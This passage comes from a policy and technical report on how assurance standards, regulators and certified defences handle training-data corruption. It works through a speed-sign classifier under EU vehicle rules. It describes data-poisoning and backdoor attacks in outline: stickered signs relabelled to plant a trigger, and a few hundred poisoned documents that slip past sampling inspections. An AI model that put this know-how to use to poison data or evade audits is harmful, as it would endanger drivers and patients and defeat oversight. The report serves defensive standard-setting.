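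A 96% pass mark would be too lenient even if inspectors looked for wrong labels. It allows 160 of 4,000 records to fail, and a collection of ten million records with the same failure rate would contain 400,000 bad ones. Levine and Feizi's budget of 392 label flips on CIFAR-10 would proportionally allow only about 31 wrong labels in 4,000.

The quotas would also miss most attacks that need only a few records. Souly and colleagues compromised their largest model with 250 documents in a training set of roughly 155 million. A random sample of 4,000 would contain any of them less than 1% of the time. A sample of 10% would contain about 25, but a filter for prohibited content is not designed to flag gibberish, and the data would pass even if the filter flagged all 25.

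TC260-003's separate rules on label quality require providers to spot-check each batch of ordinary labelled data by hand and redo any inaccurate labels they find. At least one reviewer must approve every label that serves a safety purpose. The rule for ordinary labels is closer to what certification requires, but it doesn't set a sample size or a pass mark.

### International standards for networks and data

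ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system has a stated property. Like most ISO standards, the standards in this series are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

The proofs in Part 2 apply to a trained network. An engineer specifies a range of inputs, such as all versions of a scan in which each pixel changes slightly, and tries to prove that the output stays stable across that range. The proof does not cover changes to the training data. A supplier could prove that no small change in brightness affects a patient's diagnosis, even if one flipped training label would have reversed that diagnosis. An auditor who sees "formally verified robustness" in a supplier's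 file therefore needs to ask which changes the proof covers.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning. Part 2, from 2024, defines measures for properties such as accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness, and other parts deal with managing quality. If a supplier estimates that 270 of its 50,000 labels are wrong, it can report a label accuracy of 99.46%. The standard doesn't determine whether that accuracy is good enough.

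A supplier could base a corruption budget on a count of 270 if it also allows for sampling error. ISO/IEC 5259 can therefore provide a figure that a training-data certificate needs, while ISO/IEC 24029 covers a different kind of proof. A supplier that followed both standards would still have no evidence of how its model responds to the remaining wrong labels.

### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators usually expect developers to trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no line of code corresponds to "recognise a runway". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed learning assurance as a replacement. Developers have to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will work on new data.

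EASA set out its approach in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper is guidance, not law, but companies that want approval for an aircraft system have good reason to follow it. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

Under the concept paper, developers define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data are complete and representative of those conditions. They also check the labels and keep the training, validation and test data independent of one another. EASA sets no minimum number of records because the number needed depends on the task and the operating conditions. For example, more photographs of runways in sunshine would not make up for having none in fog.

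Developers should also give quantified limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. PAC-Bayes bounds are one way to calculate such limits, but for large networks they are usually much looser than limits from a separate test set. EASA commissioned the MLEAP study to find practical methods. The study's 2024 report covers ways to assess data, generalisation and robustness, with examples including speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection of aircraft.

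EASA also wants developers to analyse how stable the learning algorithm is when the training data change, for example when someone replaces records or makes labelling errors. Of all the provisions in these documents, this is the closest to a requirement for a training-data certificate. A certified radius would be strong evidence of stability, but a developer could instead retrain the model on several altered data sets and compare the results. EASA doesn't specify how many records have to change.

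The concept paper covers only models that finish learning before they enter service, which excludes systems that keep learning in flight. A developer that retrains an approved model must treat the new version as a design change and show again that it meets the requirements.

### Medical devices that change after approval

In the United States, the law would require the clinic's supplier to get authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for most diagnostic software, but the FDA's guidance on how to apply is not binding. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on developing, testing and monitoring AI-enabled devices.

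The draft emphasizes the reference standard, the answer that counts as correct in a test. The supplier should explain how it established that answer, including who labelled the cases and how they resolved disagreements. For a suspected tumour, a biopsy is usually better evidence than one radiologist's opinion.

The FDA sets no general minimum data set size. It expects suppliers to justify the size of their studies, report uncertainty, and give results for relevant groups of patients. Reporting uncertainty reveals when data are scarce, because even a perfect score on a few malignant scans has a wide confidence interval.

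The draft lists data poisoning as a cybersecurity threat and discusses changes in performance after release. Where relevant, it recommends that suppliers describe how they will monitor a device in use. It doesn't recommend that they prove the device can withstand a stated number of bad training records.

A supplier that plans to retrain its model can ask the FDA to authorise the changes in advance. Congress created this option in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on it for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The supplier submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the supplier can make those changes without a new application.

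The plan includes acceptance criteria for each change. The supplier might promise to release a retrained model only if it recognises at least 95% of malignant scans in a protected test set. The supplier could also set a minimum certified accuracy against up to five flipped labels. Retraining invalidates the old certificates, so the supplier would have to calculate new ones each time. That would take little extra effort with a bounding method that runs alongside training, but much more with a method that trains 1,000 networks on random subsamples of the data.

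### The documents compared

| Document | Legal force | Faults addressed | Evidence accepted | Numbers set for training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Unreliable results, security risks, changes in use | Tests and documents chosen by the organisation | None |
| NIST AI 100-2 (Vassilev and colleagues) | Voluntary | Poisoning and other attacks | None required, though it describes certified defences | None |
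| *AI Data Security* (NSA) | Advisory | Supply-chain weaknesses, modified data, drift | Provenance records, hashes, signatures, monitoring | None |
| UK code and EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Voluntary | Poisoning, faulty data, drift | Data records, security tests, logs | None |
| JSP 936 (UK Ministry of Defence) | Compulsory in part for defence projects | Sparse, missing, inaccurate or poisoned data, changes in use | Provenance records, independent verification, retesting, monitoring | None |
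| TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but used in registering services | Mainly prohibited content | Inspection of samples | In TC260-003, 4,000 records with 96% passing, and 10% of the data with 98% passing |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Voluntary | Changes to a trained network's inputs | Formal proofs and other robustness tests | None |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Voluntary | Inaccurate, incomplete or unrepresentative data | Data-quality measures and management records | None |
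| EASA concept paper | Guidance for approval | Unrepresentative data, label errors, unstable learning | Data checks, limits on generalisation error, stability analysis | None |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Non-binding guidance on compulsory authorisation | Poor reference labels, unrepresentative data, poisoning, changes after release | Test results with uncertainty, change plans, monitoring plans | None |

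## Where certification breaks down in assurance standards

EU law already sets pass marks for cars that read speed-limit signs, so they are a useful case to follow from the laboratory to official approval. Suppose a manufacturer trains its sign classifier as Levine and Feizi did, splitting 39,209 images into 50 parts and training one network on each part. The networks then vote on how to classify each sign. For at least half of the test images, the vote is right and provably stays the same if an adversary inserts or deletes up to 20 training images.

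The classifier becomes part of a speed assistance system, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or slows the car down. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* sets the tests that such a system must pass. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) explain in *European AI Standards* that the AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to cars through amendments to vehicle law rather than directly.

### The road test

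The main test is a 400 km drive on public roads. The system must determine the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three road types. In separate tests, it must correctly read at least three numeric speed limit signs and at least three others, such as signs that end a limit. The manufacturer submits documents for the remaining signs.

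A system that misreads one sign in ten at random would read all six test signs correctly 53% of the time. The drive is harder to pass by luck, but a car can still pass with the wrong limit for 40 km. If poisoned data made the car misread one uncommon sign that governs 4 km of the route, the score would fall by only one percentage point. None of these tests examines the training data, so a certificate could add evidence that the drive doesn't provide.

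### Choosing the threat model

The manufacturer first has to decide which faults the certificate should cover. The people who collected and labelled the images know best how someone could have tampered with them, while the assessor usually has only their description. A certificate against insertions and deletions is broad because it also covers altered images, but each alteration counts as one deletion and one insertion, so a radius of 20 covers only ten altered images. The certificate doesn't cover an outdated map, or a sticker that confuses a cleanly trained classifier.

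Backdoors complicate the choice because certified accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't show how the car will read a sign that an attacker has altered. An adversary might insert training photographs of "30" signs with a small sticker and label them "80", then put the same sticker on a real sign. The vote still limits the attack, since 20 inserted images can change at most 20 votes on any photograph. But to benefit from this limit on the road, the car has to count the votes for each sign it meets and check that the lead is large enough. If certificates are computed only in the laboratory, the car gets no warning when the lead is too small.

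### Justifying the corruption budget

Someone must then show that the received data are within 20 changes of clean data. To rule out more than ten altered images with 95% confidence, inspectors would have to check about 9,300 randomly chosen images and find none altered. To rule out deletions, the manufacturer also needs reliable records of what its suppliers sent.

Even without an adversary, honest labeling mistakes may exceed the number of errors a certificate covers. If the training labels are wrong at the 0.54% rate that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed in CIFAR-10's test set, about 210 are wrong, which is more than even the 176 flips that Levine and Feizi could certify when only the labels could be wrong.

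The manufacturer could instead define "clean" as the data its own staff approved, mistakes included. The budget would then have to cover only later tampering, and digital signatures could justify a small budget. But the car might still repeat the staff's mistakes. A standard should therefore require manufacturers to state which version of the data they count as clean.

### Computing the certificate

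The calculation is the easiest step. Levine and Feizi trained each network in about 2.6 minutes, so training all 50 takes just over two hours on one GPU. It is harder to check that nothing in the code links the networks.

Levine and Feizi also tried histogram equalisation, which evens out the lighting in each photograph. It raised accuracy from 89.2% to 91.8% and the radius for half of the test images from 20 to 23. The certificate remains valid because the program processes each image on its own, whereas rescaling by averages from the whole training set would invalidate it. A technical file might describe both procedures as "normalisation", so an assessor who can't see the code may miss the difference.

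### Choosing a passing score

The radius of 20 for half of the test images is an experimental result, and nobody derived it from the danger of a misread sign. If a regulator required a radius of 30, 50 networks would not be enough, because their radius can't exceed 25. Splitting the training data into 100 parts leaves each network with about nine images of each sign on average. In Levine and Feizi's test, that split reduced accuracy to 55.9% and the radius for half of the test images to four.

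A regulator could choose a score that current methods can reach, such as the 58.4% that Rezaei and colleagues certified at a budget of 20. But that score would reflect the state of research in 2023, and drivers would have no particular reason to think it safe.

### The other half of the test images

With 50 parts, the vote misclassifies 10.8% of the test images even on clean data. Up to another 39% are classified correctly but have no certificate at a budget of 20. These images aren't necessarily vulnerable, since many may have a certified radius of 15 or lack a proof. A standard should require certified accuracy at several budgets so that an assessor can tell these cases apart.

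The standard should also specify what the car does when the votes are too close. The regulation provides a special signal for some cases where the system has no limit to show, and the display may add an assumed limit with a question mark. But a car that relied only on its camera and rejected nearly half of the signs would be very unlikely to show the right limit for 90% of the distance. It would need map data or more photographs of the same sign to determine the missing limits.

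For some of these signs, it is better to certify that the car won't make a dangerous mistake. Ghitu and Wicker do this for text by ruling out a particular harmful reply. Suppose 30 networks read a sign as "30", 18 as "50" and two as "80", with ties going to the lower limit. Seven changed votes can turn the reading into "50", so the ordinary radius is six. "80" wins only if it overtakes both rivals, which takes at least 16 changed votes. The car is therefore guaranteed not to read "80" at a budget of up to 15, though its guarantee of reading "30" ends at six.

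### Rare signs

Average certified accuracy can stay high even when certification fails on every image of a rare sign. If a sign makes up 0.5% of the test images, a certified radius of zero on all of them would lower certified accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A standard should therefore require results for each sign, with confidence limits. Even if all 60 independent test images of a sign are correctly classified and certified, the true success rate for that sign could be as low as 95%.

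More testing can't help if the training set has too few examples. Suppose a road sign has only 20 training images. An adversary who can delete 20 images can remove the sign from the data entirely. No method that relies on those images alone can then certify that the car would still recognise it. The manufacturer has to collect more images, accept a guarantee that covers fewer deletions for that sign, or use another source such as a map.

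### Data and components from suppliers

If one supplier provided 5,000 of the images and all of them were tampered with, a budget of 20 images would not cover the attack. A manufacturer with many suppliers could put all the images from each supplier into the same part of the training data. A bad supplier could then change only one vote, and the certificate's budget would be measured in suppliers instead of images. This would work only if each supplier's images covered most of the signs and the records of who supplied each image were reliable.

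A manufacturer that starts from a pretrained network also has to assume that the network is sound, and it may have no access to the data the network was trained on. The certificate does not cover map data either. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess the integrity and reliability of these data throughout the Union.

### What the assessor can check

The technical service, which tests vehicles for the approval authority, can judge the road test from inside the car, but to check a certificate it needs the data, code and random seeds, so that it can train the networks again and compare them with the manufacturer's. If it has only a list of votes, it can confirm the arithmetic but not that the manufacturer trained the networks separately.

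A spot check may be enough for this part. If 20 of the 50 networks differ from what the manufacturer claims, retraining five at random will catch at least one mismatch 93% of the time. If only one differs, the check will probably miss it, but that network can change only one vote. Different hardware can produce slightly different networks from the same data, so the manufacturer and the assessor would have to agree on the equipment in advance.

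An assessor who retrains the networks can check whether the calculation is right, but must still rely on the manufacturer's records for the corruption budget. Retraining starts from the same files the manufacturer used, so it doesn't show that the images were clean. Manufacturers may also resist handing over data that took years to collect.

### Updates and changes of use

The manufacturer must keep the system reliable for at least 14 years after it builds the car, and signs will change in that time. The old certificate can cover a very small update. If engineers add five images and keep all the other settings, at most five votes change, so a radius of 20 becomes at least 15. Adding a new type of sign, however, changes all 50 networks and requires a new certificate. Computing it would again take about two hours, but someone would also have to justify a corruption budget for the new images.

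A change of use can matter even if the classifier stays the same. Levine and Feizi's images show German signs, but speed-limit signs in Finland have a yellow background. A certificate computed for a photograph of a Finnish sign would still be valid, but the certified answer might be wrong. The regulation allows a system to warn the driver or to control the speed. Using the same classifier to control the speed instead of warning the driver leaves every radius unchanged but makes a misreading more dangerous, so a higher passing score may be appropriate.

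### An assurance case for the sign reader

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It begins with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For this car, the main claim might be that bad training records won't make it show a dangerously high limit. It could rest on five smaller claims:

- The received data are within 20 insertions and deletions of the approved data (supply records, signatures and inspections).
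- Within that budget, no dangerous reading can win when the lead is large enough (the certificate).
- The car handles closer votes safely (tests of the map and the warning display).
- A classifier trained on the approved data reads signs well (the road test and results for each sign).
- All of this stays true after an update (the procedure for changes).

The certificate supports only the second claim, so a tighter proof won't make the main claim more convincing to an assessor who doubts the supply records. The main advantage of setting out the argument in full is that it shows this limit, whereas a test report with a theorem in it can make the other four claims look stronger than they are. Because the manufacturer writes the case and wants approval, the assessor should look for facts that would defeat each claim, such as a break-in at a supplier.

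Neither the AI Act nor the sign-reading tests for cars requires a training-data certificate. A regulator or notified body may still have accepted one in a particular approval, but outsiders would find this hard to check because manufacturers' technical files are usually confidential.

### Matching tests to systems

The table pairs the main tests with systems they could serve. The scales come from the experiments named, and the last column is a judgement of technical fit, not a record of use.

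| Test | What it certifies | Largest demonstrated scale | Main assumption | System it could serve now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition vote | A prediction survives a stated number of inserted, deleted or relabelled records | Ghitu and Wicker: 50,000 examples, 500 language models of one billion parameters | Separate, repeatable training of each part | A sign reader or tool selector with many examples per class |
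| Random subsampling | The same for altered records, with high confidence | Rose and Oprea: 60,000 images, 10,000 networks | The adversary can't predict the random draws | A small image classifier that rarely needs retraining |
| Random label flips | A prediction survives a stated number of label flips | Rosenfeld and colleagues: 50,000 images, linear model | Clean features | A linear classifier on features from a trusted network |
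| Interval enclosure | One model's prediction survives a stated number of bad records per batch | Sosnin and colleagues: last layer of a network, batches of 6,000 retinal scans | Same seed and order | A model that needs only brief fine-tuning on large batches |
| Exact solver | One model's prediction survives a stated fault, or an attack that changes it | Sosnin and colleagues: 320 records, linear model | Same seed and order | A linear risk score based on a few hundred records |
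| Missing-value test | The same model is best however people fill the blanks | Zhen and colleagues: 60,229 hospital records | Correct labels and recorded values | A linear model on a table with few blanks |
| Fresh test cases | The error rate is below a limit | No fixed limit | Independent cases from the setting of use | Almost any classifier |
| PAC-Bayes bound | The same, without separate test cases | García-Pérez and colleagues: networks for CIFAR-10 | Training records from the setting of use | Few, because fresh cases usually give a tighter limit |
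| Conformal prediction | A set of answers contains the right one at a stated average rate | No fixed limit | Calibration cases from the setting of use | A tool that offers a doctor several possible answers |
| Limit based on distance | Accuracy falls by no more than a stated amount under a shift | Weber and colleagues: large networks for ImageNet | A known limit on the shift | A classifier facing only measurable changes in class frequencies |

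The manufacturer could use the partition vote and fresh test cases together now.

### The case for numerical thresholds

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms criticised the draft AI Act for demanding a great deal of documentation but no testable level of quality. They want every assessment to include a precise description of where the system will operate, minimum scores based on a risk analysis, and a test on random cases the developers have never seen.

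For the sign reader, the risk analysis might allow the car to read a "30" sign as a higher limit once in 10,000 encounters. Showing with 95% confidence that the error is no more frequent than this would take about 30,000 independent encounters without one. Nessler and colleagues accept that large tests are often unavoidable, but they would object to a fixed public test set because developers could tune their systems to it. The road test has a similar weakness because the manufacturer helps set the route in advance.

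Some argue that rules about the training set cannot guarantee a fair model, and they see nothing wrong with adding selected cases to the training data by hand. On this view, a regulator should judge the finished system and leave the training data to the developer.

Testing on random samples works for ordinary errors but not for backdoors. Random photographs of signs are very unlikely to include the sticker an adversary chose to trigger the backdoor, so a poisoned classifier can pass a large and well-designed test. Nessler and colleagues treat protection against malicious attacks as important but secondary. A training-data certificate is most useful here because it covers inputs that the test never sampled.

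Kilian and colleagues, who interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, also favour thresholds for some requirements. A standard that sets a result lets companies choose how to reach it, while one that prescribes a method can hold back better methods. They add that robustness standards still need metrics and thresholds for particular uses, and that the committees need more technical experts to write them. Some supporters of thresholds have a commercial interest in testing. Kilian runs the testing company CertifAI, and Doms is responsible for AI services at TÜV AUSTRIA.

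### The case for process and neutrality

Supporters of process-based standards can answer that no single number suits every system. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that robustness tests have to fit their context, and this is true even within one classifier. Deleting 20 images removes 1% of the training data for a sign with 2,000 images and 10% for a sign with 200. Numbers can also become outdated quickly. Levine and Feizi more than doubled Rosenfeld and colleagues' budget for label flips on CIFAR-10 within the same year.

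A company can follow a good process and still choose a test that its system will easily pass. *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, by the German industry association Bitkom, proposes relying on existing industry practice wherever possible. This would make compliance easier, but if developers don't already compute certificates, it would give them little reason to start.

A standard can set some thresholds and still be technology-neutral. In its request for the AI Act standards, the European Commission describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based". The 90% pass mark for speed assistance is neutral because a manufacturer can meet it with a camera, a map or both. A minimum certified radius is less neutral because it favours training methods that make strong proofs possible. A more accurate single network could fail the requirement only because nobody can yet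 calculate a useful bound for it.

Supporters of neutrality therefore have a stronger argument against a compulsory radius than against thresholds in general. A standard could require evidence, from either a proof or an experiment, that bad records within the stated budget won't cause a dangerous reading. The standard should then require disclosure of which one the manufacturer used.

### Who sets the numbers

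How often a car may misread a road sign is partly a political choice. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that heavy reliance on standards could shift regulatory power to private actors. Kilian and colleagues report that large companies dominate the standards committees, often with US technology and consulting firms in the majority. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that wider participation, such as adding more civil society groups, would supply the political and legal guidance needed to interpret the AI Act's requirements. For speed assistance, the Commission itself wrote the pass mark into a regulation, so a public authority is answerable for it.

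Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards set the process and the form of the evidence, while rules for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria. For the sign reader, the general standard could require a threat model, a justified corruption budget, results for each sign and a rule for updates. The vehicle rules could limit dangerous misreadings of each sign.

A minimum corruption budget would be harder to set, because a regulator would need to know how many bad records such data sets typically contain and how many an attacker could plausibly add. Until there is good evidence on both, requiring manufacturers to state and justify their own budgets would be more defensible than imposing the same minimum on all of them.
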